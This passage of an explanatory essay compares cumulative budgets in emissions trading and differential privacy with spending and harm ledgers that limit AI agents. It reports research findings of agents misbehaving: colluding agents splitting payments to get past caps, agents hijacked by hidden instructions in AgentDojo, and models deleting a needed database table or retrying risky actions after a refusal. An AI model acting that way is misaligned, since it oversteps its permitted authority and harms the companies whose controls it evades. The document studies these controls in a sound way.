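A company that banks an allowance has already cut its emissions, while one that borrows an allowance has only promised to cut them later. Someone has to be able and willing to keep that promise, but by then the company may have gone bankrupt or a new owner may have closed the plant. An AI agent that uses part of next month's budget creates the same problem if the company running it replaces it before the budget renews.

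A regulator could try to cover such losses with the exchange rate. If one borrower in five fails to repay, requiring 1.25 allowances back for each one borrowed restores the total on average, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But this makes careful borrowers cover the losses from careless ones, and it gives a struggling company more reason to default. It also works badly in a recession, when many borrowers may fail at once.

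Governments can break their promises about future caps. Hasegawa and Salant describe work by Biglaiser and colleagues (1995) on regulators that can't commit themselves to future rules. The best number of permits to issue later depends on how much clean equipment companies have installed by then, so such a regulator will want to depart from its original plan. Politics adds to the problem, because companies that owe allowances gain if the government loosens the cap, while companies with saved allowances want it to stay tight so that their savings keep their value.

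Most emissions markets therefore allow borrowing only over short periods. Companies in the EU can in effect use next year's allowances to cover this year's emissions. In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a market for power stations in the northeastern United States, companies settle their accounts every three years and can run short of allowances in between. California also uses three-year periods, but it requires companies to hand over allowances for 30% of their emissions each year, which limits how many allowances a company can still owe if it fails. A climate bill that passed the US House of Representatives in 2009, but never became law, would have charged interest on allowances borrowed from two to five years ahead.

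A regulator can provide much of the same flexibility without letting companies go into debt, by issuing more allowances early. In the two-period example, it could issue 60 allowances and then 40. The company would follow its cheapest plan and have no debt to default on if it went bankrupt. The government would still have to issue only 40 in the second period, when companies used to having 60 would probably ask for more.

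## Cumulative limits written as formal rules for an AI system

Environmental regulators often learn of a violation after the pollution is in the air or water. Software can check an AI system's action against a budget before the action happens, and refuse it. But a programmer needs an exact rule, and "no more than 100 a week" could mean several things.

### Six ways to write a limit

Let x(t) ≥ 0 be the charge for step t, where a step can be one action or a fixed period such as a day. The table pairs each of six rules with an environmental rule or pollutant that works in a similar way.

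| Rule | What must hold at every step | Environmental counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step limit | x(t) ≤ m | The 2 millirem limit for any hour in public areas |
| Lifetime cap | x(1) + … + x(t) ≤ B | The global carbon budget; NASA's career dose limit |
| Fixed window | Total since the last reset ≤ B | The US annual dose limit |
| Sliding window | Total over the last w steps ≤ B | The NRC's proposed 25 rem test over five years, if it applied every year |
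| Token bucket | x(t) ≤ r + savings, with savings never above b | Yearly emission allowances with limited banking |
| Decaying stock | S(t) = (1 − d)S(t−1) + x(t) ≤ K | Methane in the air |

The next table compares the most a system could use under each rule. Each step is a day, and every rule except the lifetime cap is set to allow about 100 a week in the long run.

| Rule | Most in any two days | Most in the first ten weeks |
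|---|---|---|
| 14.3 a day | 28.6 | 1,000 |
| 100 for life | 100 | 100 |
| 100 a week, resetting on Monday | 200 | 1,000 |
| 100 in any seven days | 100 | 1,000 |
| Token bucket: 14.3 a day, savings of up to 100, full at the start | 128.6 | 1,100 |
| Decaying stock: limit of 100, a seventh disappears each day | 114.3 | 1,086 |

Under the resetting budget, a system can spend 100 on Sunday and another 100 on Monday, obeying the rule in both weeks but spending 200 in two days. A factory would struggle to emit a year's pollution in the hours around New Year, but software can spend two weekly budgets within a minute of midnight. A sliding window prevents this, but it requires the ledger to store every charge from the last seven days with its date, while each of the other rules needs only one running number.

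A token bucket is a rate limit with capped banking. The system receives a new allowance of r each day and can save up to b of what it doesn't use. It starts any period of t days with at most b saved and receives rt more, so it can use at most rt + b in that period. If b is zero, the rule is a daily limit of r. If savings have no cap, the rule works like the old lifetime formula for US radiation workers.

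The decaying stock uses the same equation as a pollutant that breaks down, so it recovers more slowly than a token bucket after a system has used its whole allowance. The bucket refills by 14.3 a day and is full again in a week. The stock also frees up 14.3 on the first day, but less on each later day because less of it remains to decay, and after a week only 66 is available. A token bucket therefore suits harm that clears at a constant rate, such as a queue of requests at a server, while a decaying stock suits harm that fades in proportion to how much is left.

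### Reserving the largest possible charge

A system often can't know what an action will cost until it ends. A computing job that usually costs $10 might run all night and cost $40. If the cap is $100 and the system has already spent $70, approving the job based on its usual cost could take the total to $110.

To prevent this, the ledger can approve an action only if recorded charges, outstanding reservations and the largest charge the action could incur, m, total no more than the cap, B. If it approves the action, it reserves m. When the action finishes, the ledger records the actual charge and releases the rest of the reservation. In the example, it would refuse the job, since 70 + 40 is more than 100.

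It is easy to prove that this works for a lifetime cap. Let H be the recorded charges plus the outstanding reservations. H starts at zero, so it starts within the cap. Now suppose H is within the cap at some moment. One of three things can happen next:

- The ledger refuses an action, and H stays the same.
- The ledger approves an action, and H rises by m. The ledger does this only if H + m ≤ B, so H is still within the cap.
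- An action finishes, and its actual charge replaces its reservation. The actual charge is at most m, so H falls or stays the same.

H therefore stays within the cap after each event and, by induction, after any number of events. The recorded total is part of H, so it never exceeds B. The same argument holds for a sliding window, because old charges dropping out of the window can only lower H.

The proof holds whatever the AI system is trying to do and however capable it is, provided that m really is the largest possible charge and the system can't act without going through the ledger. The ledger must also check the balance and reserve the charge in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if $10,000 remains, two purchasing agents could both read that balance, both place $10,000 orders, and together exceed the cap.

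Agents can also exceed a cumulative limit by delegating. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) requires that when one agent passes work to another, the second agent's budget is no larger than the first's. This stops an agent from gaining a bigger budget by delegating, but by itself it doesn't limit the total. An agent with $100 could give five helpers $100 each without breaking the rule, allowing them to spend $500 between them. To keep the total within $100, the helpers need to share one ledger, or the first agent has to divide its $100 among them.

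### Why a limit on the average is weaker

Suppose an agent can make a deal that has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise costs nothing. The expected loss is $100, so the deal fits a $100 budget for expected losses. But in about one run in a hundred, the agent will lose a hundred times the budget. A ledger that reserved the largest possible charge would not allow the deal.

A limit of B on the expected total loss guarantees only that the chance of losing k times B or more is at most 1 in k. For example, an agent limited to an expected loss of $100 could have up to a 10% chance of losing $1,000.

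Even a limit on average harm is hard to guarantee. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe *CASEL*, a system that decides how closely to check an agent's actions. They consider a ledger that records, for each action, the estimated chance of failure multiplied by the damage a failure would do. They prove that the ledger keeps the expected harm of the recorded actions within budget if every entry is at least the true expected harm, given what the system knows at the time. Estimates that are right on average don't satisfy this condition. Among actions with an estimated 5% risk of failure, half might have a true risk of 1% and half 9%. If an agent happens to prefer the second kind, it will do nearly twice as much harm as the ledger records.

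Some ordinary actions have no obvious worst case to reserve for. Almost any email could conceivably lose a company its largest customer, so a ledger that reserved for that loss would block all email. A company can sometimes limit the worst case directly, for instance by giving an agent a payment card with a $500 limit. Where it can't, it may have to settle for a limit on the average or ask a person to approve the action.

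### When the budget runs out

If every action adds at least c to a running total, then n actions add at least nc. A lifetime cap of B on that total therefore ends all activity after at most B/c actions. With a cap of 100 and a minimum of 0.5 per action, the system can act no more than 200 times, however useful or careful it is.

Reservations can end activity even sooner. If each of those actions uses 0.5 units of the budget but could use 20, the ledger must block further actions once the recorded total passes 80. That happens after 161 actions, with 19.5 units unused. The system could continue longer if its operator found a tighter estimate of the most an action could use.

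If an operator counts very small harms as zero so that the system never has to stop, the limit no longer covers them, and a million of them can add up to something serious.

**Replenishment** restores part of the budget over time so that the system can keep running. Four of the six rules do this: the two windows, the token bucket and the decaying stock. The cumulative total then has no limit, which is reasonable if the harm fades or somebody repairs it, but not if the harm is lasting, as with leaked medical records.

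**Shrinking allowances** keep the lifetime cap. The system may use half the budget B on its first action, a quarter on its second, an eighth on its third and so on, so the total never reaches B. This only helps if actions can use ever smaller amounts of the budget. If the budget is 100 and every action uses at least 0.5, the eighth allowance is 0.39, which is too small for any action. A system that uses each allowance in full therefore stops after seven actions, instead of the 200 it could take at 0.5 each.

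**Renewed authorisation** means that a person reviews what the system has done and decides whether to grant another budget. After ten renewals the system may have used eleven times the original cap, so the cap limits only how much can go wrong between reviews. This is valuable if the reviewer looks for harm and is willing to refuse. If the reviewer approves every request, the cap has the same effect as a resetting budget but takes more administrative work.

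When harm never fades, renewed authorisation is the only way to continue useful work without ignoring the damage or making each action tiny. Renewal has the same weakness as a government's promise about future carbon caps, because whoever sets the limit can always raise it.

### A working example from computing: privacy budgets

Computer scientists already use budgets like these in *differential privacy*, a way to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. Whoever holds the data adds random noise to each answer. The amount of noise depends on a number called ε (epsilon), which limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any result:

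chance of a result with your data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without your data

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. When ε is 0.1, your data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. When ε is 1, your data can make it at most about 2.7 times as likely, and when ε is 16, nearly 9 million times as likely, which is hardly a limit.

Suppose a hospital reports how many of its patients have a certain disease, using ε = 0.1. A standard method adds noise that typically moves the answer by about 10. Someone who asked the same question 1,000 times could average the answers to cancel out most of the noise. The hospital therefore has to count the ε of every answer toward a total budget. A budget of 1 allows ten answers at 0.1 each.

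Privacy budgets have a mathematical advantage over most budgets for AI systems. The privacy loss from each answer can be calculated from the noise added to it, and the sum of these losses is a proven upper bound on the total loss. Nobody has a comparable proof for damage to a company's reputation.

### Filters and odometers

Early theorems about adding up privacy loss assumed that the number of analyses and the privacy loss from each were fixed in advance. But analysts and AI agents choose their next step after seeing earlier results. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduces two tools for this situation. A *privacy filter* has a fixed budget and stops the analysis before the loss can exceed it. The analyst consults the filter before each step, much as the reservation rule requires. A *privacy odometer* has no preset budget and keeps a running upper limit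 on the loss so far.

Rogers and colleagues proved that adding up the charges works for both tools, even if the analyst chooses each charge after seeing earlier results. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a way to track privacy loss while a program runs, notes that with simple addition, choosing charges along the way does not increase the total.

Simple addition often overstates the loss, because it assumes that every answer reveals as much as it could. For 100 analyses at ε = 0.1, it gives a total of 10, while a more precise theorem gives about 6.3 if a one-in-a-million chance of failure is allowed. But that theorem assumes the ε values are fixed in advance, and Rogers and colleagues showed that it can give a false limit when the analyst chooses them along the way. They built a filter that allows such choices and keeps most of the theorem's improvement over simple addition. They also proved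 that in some cases an odometer can't be as precise as a filter.

An AI agent that picks its next action after seeing the result of the last one is in the same position as the analyst. Statistical shortcuts that assume a fixed plan may therefore understate its risk, and simply adding up the worst-case charges is the safer default.

### Limits over any w consecutive steps

A service that publishes traffic counts every few minutes has to keep publishing indefinitely, so protecting everything a driver ever does would eventually require so much noise that the counts became useless. In *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* (2014), Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed protecting whatever a person does within any w consecutive steps. They proved that a sliding-window rule achieves this if it keeps the total of the privacy losses in every such window at or below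 a limit, ε.

They also considered fixed windows that reset. Any w consecutive steps can overlap two of these windows, so each window could have only half the budget. In the weekly example, the resetting budget would drop from 100 to 50. This closes the Sunday-and-Monday loophole but halves what the system can do in an ordinary week.

Banking is difficult under a sliding window because a system that uses its banked allowance must then spend less than usual. Suppose the limit is 30 over any three steps, and the system normally spends 10 on each. If it skips two steps, it can spend 30 on the third, but it must then spend nothing on the next two, because the window that starts with the third step would otherwise exceed 30. One of the schemes that Kellaris and colleagues designed works this way.

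Another of their schemes combines replenishment with shrinking allowances. With a budget of 100, it sets aside 50 for checking whether the statistics have changed enough to be worth publishing again. The first publication uses 25, half of the remaining 50, and the second uses 12.5, half of what is left. Once the first publication is outside the window, its 25 becomes available again, which brings the remainder to 37.5, so the third can use 18.75.

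The sliding window doesn't hide patterns that last longer than w. If w covers one day, the method protects a single trip to a clinic, but weekly trips over six months may still show up. More recent research makes the windows more flexible. *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) distinguishes a limit that covers recent losses from one that a person sets now for future steps. An operator who tightens an AI system's budget halfway through a task would also have to decide which kind of limit the new one is.

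### Apple's daily allowance

In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect data about such things as which emoji people use. It didn't say how large the privacy budget was, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, studied the software to find out. They found that each piece of data had an ε of 1 or 2, which is within the usual range. But the four features that Apple had announced could together use up to 16 a day, and Apple added a new allowance every day. Over a year, the permitted total came to 5,840. (One of the four features did not yet seem to work on the Mac, so the real maximum there was 6 a day.)

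Unused allowance rolled over, although critics often describe this as a daily reset. Someone who used no emoji for 20 days and then used 20 of them could send data about 10 on one day and 10 on the next. Apple's system was therefore a token bucket with no apparent cap on unused allowance, much like the old formula for radiation workers. A true reset would have prevented these bursts without changing the highest possible total over a year.

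Apple has since published its settings in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, which dates from the time of iOS 11. The overview allows one or two contributions a day for each feature, with an ε of 2 or 4 for each contribution. If every feature has its own limit, the ε values add up to 38 a day, more than twice the figure that drew the criticism, although they cover more features. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy blogger Ted, gives higher figures for two of the features, which would bring the total to 54. Apple's overview gives no lifetime cap. Apple's 2025 post about extending the method to Apple Intelligence features gave no figures for ε or daily limits.

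Apple says that it removes identifiers, doesn't store IP addresses and keeps the data for at most 18 months. This should make it much harder to combine one person's contributions, so the totals probably overstate the real risk. But this protection depends on Apple following its policy, whereas Apple had promised to protect users' data even from itself.

Many other organisations also state their limits for a short period. According to Ted, Google's reports on people's movements during the pandemic had a privacy budget of 2.64 per person per day. LinkedIn limits each analyst to 34.9 a month, so ten analysts who shared their answers could together use 349. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that what a budget covers and how long its guarantee lasts matter more than the exact number. A $100 spending limit for an AI agent likewise means little without a period and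 a list of what counts towards it.

### Separate budgets and shared ones

Browser makers are helping to write a privacy budget into a web standard. *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, would let advertisers learn whether their ads lead to purchases without tracking individuals. Each person's browser would keep the budget, deduct from it before sending a report, and send an empty report if nothing is left.

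Each budget covers a period of data, such as a week. If someone sees an ad in March and buys the product in April, the browser deducts from the budget for the week in March when the ad appeared. That budget never refills, so advertisers can't keep extracting information from that week's data. But each new week has its own budget, so there is no cap on the total information advertisers can extract over a person's life.

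The original design gave each advertiser its own privacy budget. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that separate budgets don't deliver the promised protection, even if advertisers never share what they learn. For example, a news site might use earlier results from a shoe company and a hat company to choose which one's ad to show. What the user sees and buys next then depends on both sets of results, so the shoe company's later reports can reveal more than its own budget allows. In the worst case, the privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of advertisers.

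A single budget shared by all advertisers fixes this, but a hostile company could set up many websites and use up the whole budget. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore added quotas for each site and tied them to real user actions, such as visiting a page, so that creating more websites doesn't by itself give an attacker more of the budget. The draft standard has adopted their method.

A company whose AI agents share a ledger faces the same risk. One faulty or hijacked agent could reserve the whole $250,000 for orders it never completes, and the other forty-nine would have to stop. The company could prevent this by capping how much each agent may reserve and cancelling reservations that stay open too long.

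### What the proof leaves to the world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) describes a scheme in which a verifier proves that an AI system meets its specification. However, the proof relies on a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

For a cumulative cap, the specification could be "total harm never exceeds B". The induction proof shows that recorded charges never exceed B, but the verifier must also use the world model to show that no action does more harm than its recorded charge. If harm can be up to three times the charge, the proof guarantees only that total harm never exceeds 3B. If the world model omits a kind of harm, such as damage to a supplier, the proof sets no limit on it.

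Tripathi and colleagues separate these two sources of error in a formula:

chance of allowing an unsafe action ≤ chance that the facts are wrong + chance of a wrong decision when the facts are right

A correct proof can reduce the last term to zero, but it doesn't reduce the risk from wrong facts. If the system misjudges one action in a hundred, the formula still allows up to a 1% chance, for each action, that the system approves something unsafe. A company that has proved its ledger correct would therefore gain more from improving the charges than from working further on the proof.

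Adding up the amounts counted against a limit can also fail when actions interact. A postcode, a date of birth and a person's sex may each identify nobody, but together they often identify one person. An AI system that released them in three messages might count only a tiny amount for each. In differential privacy, the noise prevents this, and the theorem about adding losses covers every combination of answers. For most other harms, the world model has to account for how the first two messages make the third more dangerous, so that the third counts for more.

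A cumulative limit can also miss harm that occurs after its period ends. Suppose a verifier proves that an agent will spend no more than $10,000 over 30 days. On day 29, the agent signs a contract that costs nothing until day 31 and $5,000 a month after that. The proof is still correct because the payments start after the period it covers. Extending the period to a year would include the first payments, but the agent could still sign a contract with payments that start after the year ends.

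The company could count the whole contract against the cap on the day the agent signs it, as with a committed dose. That is much harder for an action whose later effects nobody has measured, such as publishing software that contains a security flaw. The company could keep a reservation open in the ledger until the harm can no longer occur, but someone would still have to estimate its size, and if the harm always remains possible, the reservation would count against the cap permanently.

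## Cumulative budgets for the actions of AI agents

A correct ledger keeps recorded charges within a cap, but a company cares about its actual losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested how well capping recorded charges limits actual losses by simulating the company described earlier, which has fifty purchasing agents, a $50,000 order limit and a $250,000 tolerance for exposure.

The simulated day has 1,000 steps. Normally each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step, so the fleet proposes about 25 orders a day. A price alert raises the chance to 5% for 50 steps, which adds about 125 proposals. A typical order is worth about $15,000. The simulated agents are simple random processes, so the results don't depend on how any language model behaves.

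### How an order gets its charge

The charge for an order depends on the loss that would remain after the company had recovered what it could:

remaining loss = order value × (1 − share recovered)

The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so the expected loss is 25%. Charging only the expected loss would be too little whenever recovery went badly, so the simulated ledger charges 52% of the order's value, the loss that only one order in twenty would exceed. A $20,000 order has an expected loss of $5,000 and a charge of $10,400.

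The charge has to fit within the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the owner. Suppose these have $30,000, $18,000 and $9,000 left, respectively. The $10,400 charge fits the first two budgets but exceeds the owner's, so the software refuses the order. If all three had room, the software would reserve the charge in all of them in one step, as the reservation proof requires.

Trusted software, not the agent, determines the charge for each action. It classifies the action from the tool and the request, and later checks the receipt. A hijacked agent therefore can't reduce the charge for a non-refundable payment by calling it refundable.

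### What the shared budget prevented

With only individual limits, the fifty agents exceeded the company's tolerance in every run. Larger groups exceeded it by more, just as a limit on each factory lets total emissions grow when new factories open. The table shows average exposure as a multiple of the $250,000 tolerance.

| Agents | Individual limits only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 |
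| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

The shared budget kept all 300 runs of the fifty-agent company within the tolerance. Exposure settled near half the tolerance because the charges were cautious. Each order uses up budget equal to 52% of its value, so a budget of $250,000 covers about $481,000 of orders, which lose 25% on average, or about $120,000.

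Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once actual losses reach the tolerance. Even when it detected losses instantly, exposure ended 3% above the tolerance. With a 50-step delay, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance. The breaker acts too late because a loss shows up only after the agents have placed the orders that caused it.

A shared budget also limits what agents can gain by splitting a large payment into smaller ones, because the smaller payments together use just as much of the budget. In one test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting payments. The individual limits let all of it through, while the shared budget stopped it at $459,000, which would still be a large theft. Capping each agent's share of the budget at 5% reduced the amount to $200,000.

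### The cost to ordinary work

A budget equal to the tolerance allowed every routine order before the price alert, but only 14% of orders during the burst. Some of the refused orders might have been good purchases. Once the burst used up the budget, routine orders also had to wait for the next window.

The company can ease this by letting a person approve exceptions. With up to 50 exceptions per window, 93% of the orders after the burst could go ahead, with $75,000 in extra exposure. The exceptions are counted separately, much like planned special exposures for radiation workers, so they don't enlarge the ordinary budget. Separate budgets for workflows also help. Limiting a rogue workflow to 60% of the total budget raised the share of another workflow's orders that went through from 48% to 89%.

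Simply enlarging the budget is riskier. Doubling it to $500,000 would raise average losses to about $240,000, so ordinary variation would often push actual losses over the tolerance. In the simulation, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

An agent can also use up its budget and leave nothing useful behind. Tripathi and colleagues address this by steering the agent to save a draft or partial result once it has used a substantial part of its budget.

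Slow campaigns are harder to stop because the budget renews each window. When attackers spread a campaign over three windows, 72% of it got through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a single cap for all three windows, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, and found that it either shut down work or made no difference. Routine orders typically use about 85% of each window's budget, so they alone would exhaust such a cap partway through the second window. A longer window therefore helps only if the company can separate suspicious spending from routine orders, for instance by giving each supplier its own budget.

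### When the charges are wrong

All the successful runs used correct charges. The next table shows how often actual exposure exceeded the tolerance when the charges were wrong in some way.

| Problem | Runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges half as large as they should be | 32% |
| Agents recover much less during the burst | 59% |
| The same, but charges rise five steps into the burst | 39% |
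| Colluding agents' final payments labelled as refundable | 77% |

Halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the budget. When charges were four times too high, the company could carry out only 5% of the order value its agents proposed. Overcharging is still better than undercharging, because people notice when work stops, but the ledger doesn't show that charges are too low until losses occur.

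The 59% figure comes from a shared cause. A supplier that receives many cancellations at once may refuse most of them, so in this test recovery during the burst fell from 75% to 25%. The average order then lost 75% of its value, but the ledger had charged only 52%, so it wrongly showed that the company was within its limit.

Raising the charges during a burst works only if the company detects the burst almost immediately. Detecting the burst ten steps late was no better than having no detector. By a rough calculation, the agents propose two or three orders per step during the burst, with charges of about $20,000, so even a full budget lasts only about 13 steps.

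A price alert is only one possible shared cause. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that agents built on the same underlying model will fail together, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

Charging each action the loss it has only a 5% chance of exceeding can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise loses nothing. The chance of any loss is below 5%, so the charge is zero. Fifty independent actions like this have an 87% chance of causing at least one loss and an average total loss of $20,000, but their total charge is still zero.

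Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge this weakness and mention an alternative, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For this action it would be $8,000. The sum of these charges is never less than the expected shortfall of the whole group, even if the losses are linked, provided that each charge is correct. But a $250,000 budget would then allow only 31 such actions.

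### Do real agents act together?

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo, to see whether shared causes lead real agents to act alike. About 22% of the agents' tool calls affected the outside world, for example by paying, deleting or sending something.

In repeated runs of 165 τ-bench tasks, agents given the same task took the same external actions far more often than chance would predict. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions in a document or message can hijack an agent. Across 35 such instructions, an average of 84% of the agents that encountered a given instruction took the same external action, even though they were working on different tasks. The lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

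The AgentDojo result is the more useful of the two. Agents given the same benchmark task unsurprisingly take the same actions, because such a task usually has a correct solution. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that correlated effects are "the common case", but benchmark runs can't show how often agents in a real company face the same trigger. The traces also contain no financial losses, so they can't show whether recovery gets worse during a burst.

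Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose both the losses and the charges in the simulation, so the charges were correct by design, whereas a real company would have to estimate them. The simulation also left out refunds, which would free up part of the budget, so it probably overstates how much the budget hinders ordinary work.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested similar failures using real language models. In one of their simulated companies, five service agents deal with the same customer in turn. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit, and a shared cap limits the customer's total. The agents can look up earlier payments, and a finance agent reviews large requests. Ma and colleagues report recurring failures across the kinds of company rules they studied. Their results support the idea that permitted actions can add up to a violation, but they did not test the irreversibility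 budget as a remedy. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the purchasing study, and no company appears to have reported using such a budget in its business.

### A harm budget that made things worse

Zhang and colleagues' checking system, CASEL, can verify an action, try it in an isolated copy of the system or send it to a person for approval. It weighs the estimated chance of failure and the damage a failure would do against the resources each kind of check requires.

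Zhang and colleagues simulated thousands of runs of 20 actions each. With CASEL, 7.02% of runs included a seriously harmful mistake, compared with 14.75% for a rule that used the same amount of computing but was based only on the agent's uncertainty. When they added a ledger that limited the estimated harm in each run, CASEL's rate rose to 11.82%.

The ledger made things worse because it used checks on the wrong actions. Suppose a run has a harm budget of 0.080 and has used 0.078 after 15 actions. The next action has an estimated harm of 0.003 and needs a check because it would exceed the budget, but an earlier action with an estimated harm of 0.020 may have gone ahead without one.

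The comparison puts the ledger at a slight disadvantage because it holds computing constant but not human effort. The version with the ledger requested human approval for 4.3% of actions, compared with 8.7% for the version without it. For a given number of approvals, the two versions did about equally well.

The ledger's guarantee also holds only if no entry understates an action's expected harm, but the entry was too low for 54% of the actions that ran without a check. Harm from unchecked actions still exceeded the budget by only 10% at a strict setting and 2% at a looser one, probably because overestimates offset most of the underestimates. About half of all the harm came from actions that went wrong despite a check, and the ledger didn't count those actions.

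These results are consistent with the purchasing study. CASEL's ledger covered one agent at a time, while the purchasing budget worked because it added up the actions of many agents. A company could use CASEL's method to decide which actions to check and a shared ledger to limit the total across agents.

### Pricing each action like an insurer

An insurer sets aside a reserve against losses that are unlikely but large. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, applies this idea to single actions. Before an agent acts, the software compares the action with a safer substitute chosen in advance, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it:

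charge = risk of the action − risk of the substitute + margin for error

If the charge fits the remaining reserve, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software carries out the substitute or asks a person.

Chen tested this gate with three language models on two database tasks. One task included a table that looked unused but was needed. With a reserve of 500 units, the gate blocked every harmful action in all 30 runs. With 6,500 units, deleting the table fit within the budget. Two OpenAI models deleted it in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two out of five. The test is small, and it mainly shows that the gate enforces whatever budget it has. After a refusal, the models proposed risky actions another 1.0 to 2.4 times on average, so the gate has to withstand repeated attempts.

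A cumulative budget can't stop a single disastrous action that fits within it. When Chen replayed 360 recorded database runs, raising the reserve from 6,250 to 6,500 units increased the average loss from $227 to $947, because the extra units allowed a table to be deleted. A system with a cumulative budget therefore needs a separate limit on its most dangerous actions.

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Chen proves that splitting an action needn't reduce its total charge. The charge has to depend on the running total:

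charge = f(total after the action) − f(total before the action)

The sum of these charges is f(final total) − f(starting total), because the intermediate totals cancel. For example, suppose the first $50 of refunds to a customer carries no charge and each further dollar adds 1.5 units. The total charge for refunding $500 is then 675 units, whether the agent makes one payment or several.

This works only within one account, because an operator that opens a second one starts again from zero. A radiation worker with two employers could do the same if nobody added up the doses from both jobs. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes combining the exposure of all accounts and agents under common control.

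Chen also proves that actual losses will probably stay within the charges if each charge is very likely to be high enough. To be 95% sure that losses never exceed the charges at any point in a run of 100 actions, the proof requires each charge to be high enough with 99.95% probability. The purchasing simulation used 95% for each order. Raising that probability requires larger charges, which use up the budget sooner.

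### Why a penalty doesn't enforce a cap

A developer could instead penalize an agent for spending and let it decide which actions are worth the penalty. Like charging polluters for each tonne, this has the weakness of not fixing the total. Besanson (2026) tested the idea on computing costs in *Green SARC*. An action went ahead if its value exceeded its cost multiplied by a penalty rate, and Besanson tuned the rate so that average spending matched the budget.

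Spending still exceeded the budget in 91.5% of runs. A gate that checked each forecast cost against the money left never exceeded the budget and used 99.9% of it. Even a perfectly tuned penalty would exceed the budget in about half of runs if spending varied evenly around it. The 91.5% rate is surprisingly high by comparison, perhaps because the tuned average was slightly too high or because a few very cheap runs lowered it.

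Besanson also replayed 50,000 requests from a real AI service, and the gate again stayed within budget every time. When the budget was half of what the requests had originally used, the gate admitted 36% of actions, and only 14% of tasks were completed. Many tasks stopped partway because the gate checked each step without accounting for whether the budget would cover the rest.

The gate adds a margin to each forecast. On records of real conversations, a margin meant to cover 95% of cases covered only 92%, because the errors didn't follow the bell curve that Besanson assumed. A margin based directly on past errors covered about 95%. The released software, still an early version, uses the bell curve.

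Computing costs are unusually easy to learn because every call produces a bill. In Besanson's tests, the forecasts came close to their best accuracy after roughly 20 observations. A company can't wait for that many database deletions before estimating how much harm a deletion causes.

### The budgets companies already use

Companies already use alerts, automatic cut-offs and prepaid wallets to limit what their agents spend on computing, but according to Khan (2026) these act only after a call is under way. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, drawn from public reports about 21 software frameworks. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

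Khan's tests also show why a ledger has to check the budget and reserve from it in one step. Agents sharing a simple counter that didn't do this overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent when the counter was properly locked.

Even here, the largest possible charge can be hard to know. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. The method can't reliably cap spending on models that reason before answering, because AI providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length doesn't cover. Spending is also a poor measure of harm, since a call that costs a few cents can delete a database.

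### Pricing unlike effects

Losing money, exposing private data and shutting down a service are hard to compare, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that some companies may need a separate budget for each. Even purely financial effects differ, because some payments can be refunded and others are final. When their ledger charged these two kinds of payment differently, the total value of the orders it carried out was 1.8 times the total under a ledger that charged every payment at its full value.

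A budget set for one job also doesn't transfer well to another. Chen needed a reserve of 289 units to let agents use half of their weighted authority in customer refunds, but 6,457 units to do the same in database work.

The correct charge against a budget can change after the software has approved an action. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) gives a similar example from insurance. A company's rules require a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. An agent checks one customer's file and finds $210,000, so no review is needed. Another document then adds $75,000, but nobody checks the total again. In the same way, an order may be refundable when an agent places it but later become final, so the ledger needs to update the charge when that happens.

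The biggest obstacle is a lack of data on actual losses. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers proposing a system to compensate people for agents' mistakes considered accurate pricing the real bottleneck. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that insurers use tests of agents to estimate the chance of failure, deliberate attacks to estimate the worst losses, and incident reports to check the results. Its formula also includes a factor for accumulation, the risk that many losses occur at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) found that prices based on the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions were more accurate than a flat price for each product, even for a type of customer left out when the prices were set.

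### Unknown actions and missing dose records

When the software can't identify an action, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would charge the highest rate among the types it could be. Chen's gate considers up to five plausible interpretations of an unclear request and uses the highest charge. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes experimental software for running agents. When it isn't clear what happened after an action started, the software charges the full amount reserved unless a better measurement is available.

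Radiation rules deduct an assumed dose from a worker's remaining allowance when the worker's records are missing. A high default deduction from an AI agent's budget likewise gives software developers a reason to supply missing information about their tools, since they want customers to be able to use those tools within the budget.

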